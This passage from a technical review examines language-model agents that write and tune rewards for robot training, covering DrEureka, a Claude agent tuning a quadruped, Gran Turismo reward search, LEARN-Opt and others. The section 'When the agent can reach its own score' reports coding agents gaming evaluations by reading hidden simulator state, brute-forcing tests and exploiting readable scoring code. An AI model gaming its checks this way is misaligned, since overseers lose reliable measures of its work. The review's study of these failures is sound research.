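The scores would be comparable if all 16 policies ran under one common set of simulated conditions that none of them had trained on, which would take very little computation. This would not show whether the policy that does best in simulation also does best on the robot, and evidence on that is scarce. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, concludes that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the robot. In one system it covers, programs that succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials succeeded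 in 62 of 80 real ones. In another, a controller for steering an endoscope looked sound when the team replayed recorded data, then failed all 16 real attempts. The Go1 policy trained with plain Eureka's reward failed similarly, with the higher speed in simulation but unable to take a step in the lab.

The project page suggests giving GPT-4 the real failures as feedback so that it can adjust its designs in the next round. DrEureka runs real trials only at the end and does not feed failures back into the reward search. If GPT-4 had been told that the first Go1 fell on its face, it might have added the missing height term itself. Each round would need new trials on the robot, including some with policies that trip the motors or make the robot fall.

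## A coding agent tunes a quadruped's weights in Isaac Lab

In DrEureka, a fixed script prompted GPT-4 to write rewards and physics ranges and handled the other steps. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to files and a command line, also does the script's job. It can change any part of the training code, start runs, read the logs and decide what to try next. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, document one such agent tuning a walking robot's reward over more than 70 experiments.

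The DHAV1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, had to follow velocity commands over rough ground in Isaac Lab. The agent was Claude, Anthropic's language model, working through OpenCode, a program that lets a model edit files, run shell commands and manage background jobs. The agent had four GPUs, and most large runs simulated 4,096 copies of the robot. A person gave short instructions, such as to tune both ordinary PPO and HIM (hybrid internal model, another way of training walking policies) or to consult published code, and the agent decided the details. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes the work as taking place "within human-directed research waves".

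### Fourteen waves

The agent worked in waves of a few runs each, and every wave followed the same steps:

1. Read the logs, the reward breakdowns and any error messages.
2. Settle on one likely cause of trouble.
3. Edit the weights, the configuration or the code.
4. Launch runs on the free processors, often several at once.
5. Stop runs that hang or learn nothing, and replace them.

The agent reads the logs where AutoRL uses a Gaussian process. This is less principled, but it lets the agent look for causes outside the reward. Many early runs froze partway through, and a search over weights alone would have blamed the weights. The agent tried softer penalties, different memory settings and fewer robot copies, but the freezing continued. In wave 6 it traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes, and switched to a mixture of random roughness and slopes.

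The diagnosis was useful but incomplete, since only about 30% to 50% of runs finished in the waves that followed. Wave 11 was the first in which every run finished. The fix also made the task easier, because the robot no longer had to cross boxes or stairs. The best velocity error of any run fell from 0.38 in wave 3 to 0.263 in wave 12, but the ground became smoother in between, so the improvement can't be due to the weights alone.

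### Borrowed terms and a sweep

In wave 7 the agent read an open-source training setup for four-legged robots and copied four reward terms that its own setup lacked. The first rewards a gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together. The second penalizes differences in air time between the feet. The third encourages symmetric joint motion, and the fourth concerns foot contact when the robot has no command to move. Eureka would have written such terms from scratch. Copying terms that already work on a similar robot seems a sensible shortcut, and many engineers would do the same.

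The agent then tuned the weights, mostly changing one at a time and combining the changes that helped:

| Weight | Values tried | Value in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking (linear / turning) | 5/2.5, 7/3.5, 8/4 | 7/3.5 |
| Diagonal gait | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Body height and orientation penalties | −5, −7, −10, −12 | −10 |
| Unequal air time | 0, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8 | −6 |
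| Contact force | −0.01, −0.02 | −0.01 |

Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that the agent searched this space thoroughly, but the listed values make 1,008 combinations and the whole study had about 70 experiments, many of them on the freezing problem. Changing one weight at a time can show that no single change improves the current setting, but it can miss two changes that help only when made together.

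The study contains an example of weights whose effects depend on each other. In wave 7, a run with penalties of −10 on height, −10 on orientation and −0.1 on contact force had a return of −0.85, and every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. The agent then tried milder penalties. Four waves later, the best setting found up to then again used −10 for both height and orientation, but with strong tracking rewards and a much smaller contact penalty. An optimizer that had ruled out −10 after the wave 7 failure would have missed this setting.

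### Doubling every weight doubles the return

Isaac Lab logs the return of every run, so an agent that reads logs will be tempted to rank its runs by return. A short derivation shows why it shouldn't. Multiply every weight by the same positive number c. Any policy π then earns

J(π; cw) = cw₁Φ₁(π) + … + cwₙΦₙ(π) = c · J(π; w)

The factor c is the same for every policy. If walking earned more than standing under w, it still does under cw, so the best policy stays the same:

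π*(cw) = π*(w)

Its return, however, is c times as large. A search that ranks candidates by return will prefer 2w to w, and 4w to 2w, although the best robot moves identically under all of them. If the weights have an upper limit, the search will push toward the limit. (In practice PPO may respond a little to the scale, since one of its networks has to predict the larger returns.)

*SUN* (2026), a system in which a language model chooses reward weights for each stage of a task, divides the reward by the sum of the weights. Weights of 1 and 2 are then equivalent to 2 and 4, but returns under different weights still aren't comparable. In the toy example of walking, lunging and standing, the best policy would have a normalized return of 10/1 = 10 with an energy weight of 0, and 4/2 = 2 with a weight of 1. The search would still switch off the energy penalty and produce a policy that lunges.

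Raising only some of the weights causes a similar problem. A tracking reward is never negative, so raising its weight increases the total reward of any policy that tracks commands at all, even if the policy has learned nothing new.

In wave 13 of the quadruped study, the agent raised the tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, and the return rose from 153.4 to 174.1. The higher weights account for the whole gain. Tracking supplied nearly all of the return in the earlier run, and both weights grew by a factor of 8/7, so the old policy would have scored about 153.4 × 8/7 = 175 under the new weights. The robot got worse at following commands, with its velocity error rising from 0.263 to 0.282.

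The agent ranked its runs by that velocity error, the gap between commanded and actual horizontal speed, which contains no weights. Across the seven later settings for which Khandelwal and Gupta give both numbers, the two rankings disagree about the winner:

| Run | What changed | Return | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | tracking weights 8/4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| 43 | tracking weights 7/3.5, gait 1 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
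| 53 | height penalty −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| 52 | gait 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 63 | as 58, air-time penalty −6 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 58 | gait 0.5, height and orientation −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 71 | gait 0.25, air-time penalty −6 | 151.1 | 0.272 |

Ranked by return, the agent would have chosen the run with the worst velocity error of the seven. The best run comes fifth.

Khandelwal and Gupta explain this well but then make the same mistake in their summary of progress. They report that return rose roughly 16-fold, from about 7 in wave 1 to 116.3 in wave 8. Between those waves the agent changed the reward weights and terms, the terrain and the training method, so the ratio means very little.

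Return is still a fair way to compare snapshots of one policy trained under one fixed reward. In a survey of agents that write programs for robots, Li and colleagues report that only four of the 30 design choices in the Bird's-Eye View study of reward design clearly helped, and that comparing snapshots by return was one of them.

Velocity error was also a better score than survival. The HIM policies often lasted until the time limit without falling, but they did so by standing still, as the toy robot did when its energy penalty was too heavy. The HIM policies' velocity error stayed above 1.4.

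### How much the late gains mean

The error was 0.266 in wave 11 and 0.263 in wave 12. This difference of about 1% could easily come from the random seed, and the study gives no measure of how much the error varies between seeds. If changing the seed typically moves the error by 0.004, picking the best of 20 equally good settings would by luck produce almost all of the improvement from 0.271 in wave 10 to 0.263 in wave 12.

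Khandelwal and Gupta write that they reproduced the best run five times on different processors, but they name only runs 63, 64 and 72, and run 63 is the original. Run 72 matches run 63 in every printed digit, with a return of 153.4 and an error of 0.263. Runs with different seeds rarely agree that closely, so the repeats may have reused the seed. If they did, they show that the simulation is repeatable, but they don't show that the weights would work as well with another seed.

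The study also reports conflicting errors for tracking weights of 7 and 3.5, with 0.27 in one section and about 0.32 in another. The second section reports a lower error of about 0.29 for weights of 5 and 2.5, so whether the agent's increase from 5 to 7 helped depends on which figure is right. Even if 0.27 is right, the comparison is uneven, because the 0.29 comes from a run measured after 991 training updates and the 0.27 from one that completed 2,000.

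Khandelwal and Gupta also describe each step down to 0.263 as a real improvement confirmed by changing one variable at a time. But wave 11 changed several weights at once, and the step before it, printed as 0.27 to 0.271, isn't an improvement.

Some settings in the sweep never finished training because the simulator hung. More than half the runs in a wave could hang, so one hung run is weak evidence against its weights. The agent treated several of these settings as harmful or useless, but some may have been fine.

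The larger claim, that an agent can do much of the work of reward tuning, has better support. The agent recovered from crashes, found useful terms in other people's code and ended with a robot that stays up in 97% of episodes. The study doesn't show whether the agent did this better or faster than a graduate student would have, because it covers one project and no human did the same job for comparison. Khandelwal and Gupta acknowledge this, and also that some of the evidence comes from logs instead of standardized tests.

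### What a log doesn't show

Velocity error is a good measure of how well the robot follows commands, but a robot can track speed closely while stamping, twisting its body or straining its motors. The sweep cut the diagonal gait weight from 1 to 0.5 partly because looser gait enforcement left the policy freer to reduce velocity error. That may be a good trade, but it's impossible to tell from the score, which doesn't measure the gait.

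Measurements in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) show how badly this can go. Bora trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 meters tall with PPO, adjusting the reward by hand without an agent or automated search. The policy controlled ten leg joints and a waist joint that turns the torso. Bora had taken the reward configuration from a robot that turns with its hips, and for rough terrain this meant removing the penalty on waist movement.

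The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every single step. By the logs, this was an improvement:

| | Waist at its limit | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Episodes ending in a fall | 2.8% | 5.3% |

The returns aren't comparable because they come from different rewards. The fall rates are comparable, and they also favor the twisted robot. Bora writes that every logged statistic improved. An outer loop that ranked these two rewards by return or by fall rate would have picked the one without the waist penalty. Using a score that doesn't depend on the reward weights fixed the quadruped search, but it wouldn't have helped here if that score was the fall rate.

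Bora gives a simple explanation for why the joint went all the way to its limit. Suppose that turning the waist adds a little to the return, say 0.1 per radian, perhaps because it helps with balance. With no penalty, every extra degree increases the return, so the best angle is the limit, however small the benefit. With a penalty of μ times the angle squared, the best angle is 0.1/(2μ) radians, where the slopes of the benefit and the penalty cancel. If μ = 0.5, this is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If μ = 0.05, it is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, so the waist would still turn to its 45-degree limit.

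A search scored on return would choose μ = 0, as it would for any penalty. Bora's final reward function instead rewards the policy for moving the waist joint to a commanded angle, which is zero half the time.

In another of Bora's examples, the policy drifted on every command to stand. The tracking reward had the same bell curve as DrEureka's selection score, which is almost flat near zero error, so a robot told to stand still gets 85% of the maximum reward while drifting forward at 0.2 meters per second. If drifting makes balance even slightly easier, the best policy drifts. A larger weight on the same curve reduces the drift but can't eliminate it. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, active only when the command is zero, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

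Training logs also record the policy's behavior with the random noise that PPO adds to its actions for exploration. In one of Bora's experiments, the humanoid was supposed to lift a foot, and in the training log the foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height. With the noise switched off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. Random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised its measured height while it still carried much of the robot's weight. The quadruped study also relies on logged values, so it is open to the same kind of error, though its velocity measure is probably harder to distort this way than a height threshold.

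An average can also hide a failure. Bora's training program made the leg-lift motion harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The hip that had to do the lifting missed its target by 59 degrees, about 1 radian, but only for part of the motion, and the other joints were close to their targets. The average error was therefore 0.06 to 0.07 radians, and the program raised the difficulty at every opportunity.

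### A wrong answer that more robots won't fix

A careful team might replace the training logs with a separate test, but when Bora tried this for pushes, the ranking was nonsensical. The test started all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. A sideways push of 0.5 meters per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while one of 2 meters per second from the same side knocked over 50%.

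The fault was that the robots all started together, so they were all at about the same point in their walking cycle when the push came. A robot is much easier to knock over at some points in the cycle than at others. Suppose a push topples the robot only during 0.2 seconds of a one-second cycle, so the true fall rate is 20%. A synchronized test will give either nearly 0% or nearly 100%, depending on when in the cycle the push comes. Testing 32,000 robots instead of 32 makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

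Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, longer than one walking cycle. The fall rates now rose with the strength of the push:

| Robots that fell | 0.5 m/s push | 1 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

An outer loop that used the first version of this test as its selection score would have favored policies whose stride happened to be at a safe point when the push came. Retraining with new seeds might not reveal this bias, because the new policies would also face a synchronized push.

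Because of a second bug, Bora's test script reported the strongest push that robots survived in at least one direction, but the claim being tested covered every direction. The result looked good even though robots pushed from another side fell 38% of the time. These mistakes are easy to make, and an agent that writes its own evaluation code can make them too.

All of Bora's results come from simulation and a single training seed. That is enough to show that failures like those in the waist and push-test examples happen, but not how common they are.

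### Other agents that write and tune rewards

A few other 2026 systems have agents run the outer loop, and most of them give the agent more than logs. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. For reward tuning, a main agent starts helper agents that each try a change in a separate folder, train a policy and return a summary. Their evidence includes videos of the robot. The main agent compares the results, chooses the next changes and writes down lessons for later projects.

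The HARBOR team compared their method with Eureka and REvolve on four tasks in Isaac Lab, giving all three the same language model and the same amount of time. On two easier tasks, all three succeeded more than 93% of the time. On stacking cubes, HARBOR succeeded 88.5% of the time and the other two never did. On putting an object into a drawer, HARBOR reached 93.9%, REvolve 36.3%, and Eureka zero. The team credits the behavior feedback, which showed that the robot wasn't lifting the object high enough and was hitting the drawer.

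HARBOR's agents also started with advice written by people, which Eureka and REvolve did not have. In a separate test on a simple pushing task, the full system wrote a working reward in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 without the templates and advice. So some of the lead over Eureka reflects what the engineers already knew. Without the automatic checks between stages, the system succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In that version, one stage also reported success in all ten attempts, which masked a fault in the code that renders the videos. Such a fault is serious if the agent relies on the videos to find out that the robot is misbehaving.

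Code that runs without error is particularly weak evidence that a training setup works. According to Li and colleagues, Je-Gal and colleagues had Claude Code build training setups for Isaac Lab tasks from scratch. On three of the tasks, the code ran without error in 9 of 10 attempts, but no attempt produced a successful policy.

*PhySA* (2026) uses a narrower loop for a humanoid. At intervals during training, a program checks whether progress has stalled in the knees, the leg swing or the center of mass, and changes only the matching reward terms. The policy also receives reward from a vision-language model that grades how the humanoid looks. In an early pilot, the policy learned to sit after the model gave near-zero grades to a humanoid that was still falling over.

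### When the agent can reach its own score

Khandelwal and Gupta's agent could edit the rewards, the terrain and the training code, and its change of terrain altered the conditions under which it measured velocity error. Li and colleagues warn that when an agent can revise the whole training setup, one edit can change both the robot's behavior and the measurement used to judge it. Khandelwal and Gupta describe no attempt by their agent to cheat, and nothing in their results suggests one.

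Some agents have exploited such access. In work covered by the same survey, Tsui and colleagues let a coding agent improve robot programs against a success test it could run without limit. They disqualified two of its solutions, which had read the simulator's hidden state or searched exhaustively for something that passed.

Huang and colleagues, also covered there, measured what access to the scoring code does. An agent revised a library of skills and notes that a second, unchanging agent used to control a robot. In one version the first agent could read the code that scored each task, and in the other it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On 16 tasks where the scoring code disagreed with the written instructions, the results were:

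| How the agent learned | Success by the original scoring code | Success by scoring that follows the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scoring code | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Seeing only success or failure | 27.8% | 47.2% |

Reading the code nearly doubled the score without improving performance on the requested task. This is a quantified example of gaming at the search level, although it isn't reward tuning.

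## Searching without a hand-written score

Eureka, URDP and the agent that tuned the quadruped ranked their candidates by a formula that existed before the search began. Some tasks have no such formula. The designers of a racing game may want a computer driver that wins without being a bad sport, but sportsmanship depends on who caused a collision and whether an overtaking car left the track. Turning those judgments into a score would be most of the work of writing the reward. A person could watch every trained policy instead, but a search on Eureka's scale would require watching up to 400 videos per task.

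Two systems from 2025 replace the hand-written score with a language model, which either compares recordings of the policies or writes the metrics used to rank them. Two papers from 2026 keep a success measure and study when a short training run gives a search reliable information about a reward.

### A model compares racing drivers

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, searched for a reward that would train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, in one car on one track. (This is Michel Ma, not Yecheng Jason Ma, who led the work on Eureka.) They stated the goal in a single phrase, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared their results with GT Sophy, a driver trained by reinforcement learning that outraces top human players. Game designers and reinforcement learning experts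 refined GT Sophy's reward over time. That reward has eight terms, including one that is meant to identify which car was at fault in a collision.

The search runs for four rounds, and each round has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the names, types and comments of the variables that the game exposes, but not the game's code. It describes a set of reward terms in words, then writes them as Python with a weight for each. It does this ten times.
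2. A filter discards five of the ten rewards.
3. A variant of SAC trains one driver with each remaining reward, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1, which can process images, compares the five drivers two at a time, making ten comparisons.
5. A Bradley-Terry model, the method that R\* uses to fit its numbers, turns the comparisons into a ranking.
6. A person watches the top driver and writes a comment. The comment, the winning reward and the history of its terms go into the next prompt.

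Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trains 20 drivers for a fifth of that time each, the equivalent of four full training runs, before a full run with the final reward. To speed up learning, drivers after the first round also train on the previous winner's recorded experience.

### Filtering rewards before training

The filter is meant to save some of this expense by using the reward alignment metric that Muslimani and colleagues proposed. Earlier rounds leave behind pairs of recordings and the judge's verdict on each pair. The system calculates the average reward per time step that a new reward function would have given each recording, and checks whether it prefers the same one as the judge:

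alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A reward that agrees with the judge on 8 of 10 pairs has an alignment of 0.6. The calculation needs no training, so it takes almost no compute.

The filter had too little data in these experiments, with no comparisons in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. When Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 comparisons from all ten of their searches, alignment predicted the judge's later preferences clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

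Even 100 may be optimistic because the test samples from the same 400 comparisons it then predicts, so a comparison can help predict itself. A reward presumably favors the driver trained on it, so every comparison that driver wins raises the reward's alignment.

### Clean driving depended on the human comments

For the final test, each driver started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The team ran 100 races per driver and kept the middle half. It measured the time spent touching other cars and, because some drivers had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, the time spent off the track. Any driver that did worse on these measures than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers counted as finishing last. The test still relied on hand-written limits, which GT Sophy met by definition.

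The team ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system:

| | Full system | One reward per round, with human comments | Five rewards per round, no human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best driver's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

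GT Sophy's distance was 318 meters, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series had a distance of 549 meters. The 243 meters is impressive for a search that started from one phrase, but it came from the best of ten searches. A typical search produced a clean driver that finished behind GT Sophy.

The middle column shows the team's version of Text2Reward, which has no judge because there is only one driver to judge. It still produced eight clean drivers. Adding the judge and four more candidates per round raised the number to ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the human comments cut the number to three, so the comments did more for clean driving than the judge.

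That comparison may understate what a model could contribute. In the version without human comments, a language model's summary of the driver's behavior replaced them. The summary was not supposed to include opinions about whether the behavior was good or bad, but the next prompt introduced the feedback as "ground truth". GPT-4o presumably received a neutral description instead of criticism. A model told to point out faults might have done better. The human comments came from one of the paper's authors, who knew the game well.

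The drivers in the final test had also trained from scratch for five times as long as the ones the judge compared. A driver may learn to cut corners only once it is fast enough to gain from it, and the judge could not reject any final driver that did.

All 200 rewards that the full system generated contained terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, but only 7 specifically penalized overtaking off the track. The rewards differed mainly in their weights. When the team adjusted each reward's weights to match the best reward found, nearly all of them reproduced it almost perfectly on recorded laps. The team then retrained drivers on two of the poorer rewards with adjusted weights. One reward produced a better driver, and the other produced a driver that gained places in the race but collided more. Two rewards can therefore give almost identical scores on recorded laps and still train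 drivers that behave differently.

### What the judge receives

A four-lap race takes 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge gets only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. The system cuts this footage into 15-second clips at ten frames per second and adds the game's data for each frame. GPT-4.1 describes and compares the two drivers clip by clip, and a language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better driver, with no option to declare a tie.

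To check these verdicts, the team picked ten rounds at random and asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of drivers from the same videos. At least two people judged each pair, and none of them knew the model's choice.

| Who was compared with the human judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another human | 78.5% |
| The model, with game data and video | 74.1% |
| The model, with game data only | 71.5% |
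| The model, with video only | 63.0% |

The full judge agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other, which is good evidence that it can replace a person in ranking ordinary drivers. But most of its accuracy comes from the game data. Adding video improves it by less than three points, and with video alone the model does only 13 points better than guessing, which would agree half the time. For a fault that no variable records, such as an ugly gait, a judge like this one would have to rely on video, its weaker source.

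The test also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. If the errors are random, ten comparisons per round will average out many of them. If the judge consistently overlooks a driving fault, a search will keep favoring drivers that commit it.

The short recording creates one such blind spot, because a driver that cuts a corner on the third lap looks as clean as one that never does. Likewise, a clip of the toy robot that lunges and falls would show a fast, successful start if the clip ended before the fall. In principle, the system could easily fix this by sampling clips from the whole race.

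The search does fairly little to exploit these weaknesses. The driver trains on the reward code and never on the judge's verdict, so it can't learn to exploit the judge directly. The weaknesses can affect the result only through selection among the 20 drivers trained in each search. Using a model's grades as part of the reward is riskier. In *PhySA*, a humanoid trained that way learned to sit.

The judge can rank policies on qualities that nobody has put into a formula. A score based on finishing position would favor an illegal shortcut, but the judge's prompt defines what counts as out of bounds, so the judge can mark down a driver who takes one. Ma and colleagues also asked for a car that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. People who watched the results thought one search was enough for each, though the team can't say how close the drivers came to the best possible.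 Eureka's user study, in which most viewers preferred the slower humanoid, also supports judging by sight.

### LEARN-Opt: a model writes the metrics

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, in which a language model writes both the rewards and the score used to rank them. The user describes the robot and its task in plain language. The model writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy with each one in Isaac Lab and records the robot's movements as a table of numbers.

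The model then plans a metric in words, such as average forward speed, and turns it into a program that measures and ranks the policies. The system does this three times to produce three programs, which the paper calls a council. The reward with the most votes becomes the starting point for the next eight. Later rounds use the same three programs, so candidates from different rounds are measured in the same way.

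The team tested the council on 150 sets of trained candidates from three tasks, measuring how often it picked the same winner as the team's own formula. That formula was average speed for the two running robots and the share of time the drawer was open for the robot arm. Accuracy rose with the number of voters up to three and fell when each voter used more than one metric. The paper gives the accuracies only in a chart, and the team used the same test to choose the settings.

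No person watched the policies in this check. It shows that the model can often reconstruct an obvious formula from a task description, which saves an engineer from writing it. But the reconstructed formula has the same gaps as the original, so a council that measures speed can favor an ugly gait, as Eureka's score did.

Using one model to write both the reward and the metric adds another risk. If the model misreads the description, it can reward the wrong behavior and write a metric that scores that behavior highly. The three voters may share the error, like R\*'s critics. The paper gives weak evidence that separate models help. On the humanoid task, the only combination that beat the default reward used GPT-4.1 nano for the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini for the metrics. But it was one of seven combinations, each represented by its best run, so its success may have been luck.

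The team repeated the whole search ten times per task and retrained each final reward with four new seeds:

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average search | LEARN-Opt, average search | LEARN-Opt, best search | LEARN-Opt with the team's metrics, average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
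| Drawer, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The average search did worse than the default reward on every task, for both Eureka and LEARN-Opt, so the paper recommends running several searches and keeping the best. But the team used its own hand-written metrics on the new seeds to identify the best search. A user without such a metric can't do that and will probably get results closer to the average, unless the council can also rank the ten finalists, which the team didn't test.

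The last column shows how much the self-written metrics hurt performance. On the ant, replacing them with the team's metrics raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. On the humanoid and the drawer, the change made almost no difference, so the metrics weren't the main obstacle there.

LEARN-Opt also fitted its rewards to one seed, because every training run during the search used the same one. On that seed the ant's average speed was 6.27 and the average drawer score was 0.36, but on new seeds they fell to 5.30 and 0.15.

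### Warnings from the training log

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to diagnose a bad reward. Its main tasks are small grid worlds such as DoorKey, where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The game reports success, so this search has a score, but the rules show what happens when such a signal is missing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, and PPO trains with it for 500 episodes. Automatic rules then look for trouble, and the model revises the reward, up to three times, before a full run of 3,000 episodes. Two rules can fire in a trial run of this length:

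- If the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking.
- If both the return and the success rate are below 0.1, it warns that the reward is too weak.

One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. This is policy-level gaming. Twenty-five forward steps earn enough to trigger the first warning.

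However, the first rule depends on the scale of the weights. An agent with a return of 0.4 and a success rate of 5% triggers neither rule, but multiplying all the weights by ten would trigger the first one without changing the best policy. A model that revises a reward in response to a warning could therefore remove the warning just by shrinking the weights. The paper reports no such case, but the rule does not distinguish this from a real repair.

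False alarms were a bigger problem in practice. The simulated runners HalfCheetah and Hopper have no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside returns of around 2,000. This triggered the reward hacking warning in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms.

For running tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares the return in the two halves of the trial run. A drop of more than 10% or a change of less than 5% triggers a warning. Return is a fair measure within one run, but it can't detect gaming, because it also rises when a policy exploits its reward.

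The false alarms did less measurable damage than this account suggests:

| Return | One reward, no revision | Revision with false alarms | Revision with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
| Hopper | 485 | 525 | 472 |

The standard deviations are in the hundreds, and on Hopper the version with false alarms scored highest. Training with Hopper's default reward for as many episodes as that version used in its trial and final runs combined gave a score of 882. The robot needed more training, and the model could not have learned that from any of the diagnoses.

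On the grid worlds, revision reached 97.6% success on a large version of DoorKey, compared with 58.3% for a single generated reward, and 86.7% compared with 31.2% on a harder task, KeyCorridor. Stricter tests weakened the case for the warnings. Much of the gain came from a fixed list of common mistakes in the prompt. When the single reward and the revised one started from the same detailed prompt, none of the six differences across three language models and two tasks was statistically significant after correction. A small population search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did at least as well as revision on average, with 98.4% success against 94.6% on DoorKey and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor.

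The study also shows how misleading a few seeds can be. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100% over three seeds, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of false alarms. In the same experiment, removing a third rule, for stalled progress, lowered success from 71% to 18%. That rule needs more than 1,000 episodes of data, so it could never have fired in a 500-episode trial. Since success changed by 53 points when an inactive rule was removed, the 29-point gain is weak evidence about the reward-hacking rule.

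### When a policy is too weak to test a reward

A selection score can also be correct but useless early in training. If no candidate's policy has yet opened the drawer, every reward scores zero. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when such comparisons become informative. The method pauses training, copies the current policy once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly with its own reward and compares their success at the task. All copies start from the same policy, so differences in early luck don't affect the comparison.

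The team repeated each comparison and called it reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the time by a clear margin. On the drawer task, which had three candidate rewards, no comparison was reliable at checkpoint 500. The first reliable comparisons came at checkpoint 1,000 when the copies trained for 200 or 400 updates, and at checkpoint 1,500 when they trained for 50 or 100.

The reward that ranked higher also depended on how long the copies trained. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward ranked higher when copies trained for 50 or 100 updates and another when they trained for 400, and both results passed the reliability test. At checkpoint 2,000, no comparison passed, so a stronger policy did not always make the ranking clearer.

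The team then trained policies on an easy, dense reward for 50 epochs before switching to a reward closer to the real task. Over eight seeds, peak success averaged 0.389, compared with 0.215 for training on the later reward throughout, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Final success was 0.163, compared with 0.022. Giving the single-reward baseline the extra training used for the comparisons raised its peak to 0.339 but left its final success at 0.019, so the better evidence for switching is that the policies kept more of their skill.

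There is less reason to credit the comparisons for the timing of the switch. If checkpoints are numbered by epoch, as the paper's other experiments on switch times suggest, the switch at 50 came long before the first reliable comparison. The team chose this schedule from a few fixed ones using three seeds. On the other five seeds, it averaged 0.394, while the per-seed results for the later reward alone average 0.259.

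With rewards written by a language model, switching raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Wu and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to check a few candidates, not as a universal schedule. With ten candidates, it identified the best one only half the time, so it could not reliably screen a batch of 16 from Eureka.

The Gran Turismo judge ranks drivers after a fifth of their full training, so, like Hyperband and PBT, it may discard a reward whose driver would peak late. Fully training a driver on each of the five rewards from a few rounds, then asking the same people to rank the finished drivers, would show how often this happens.
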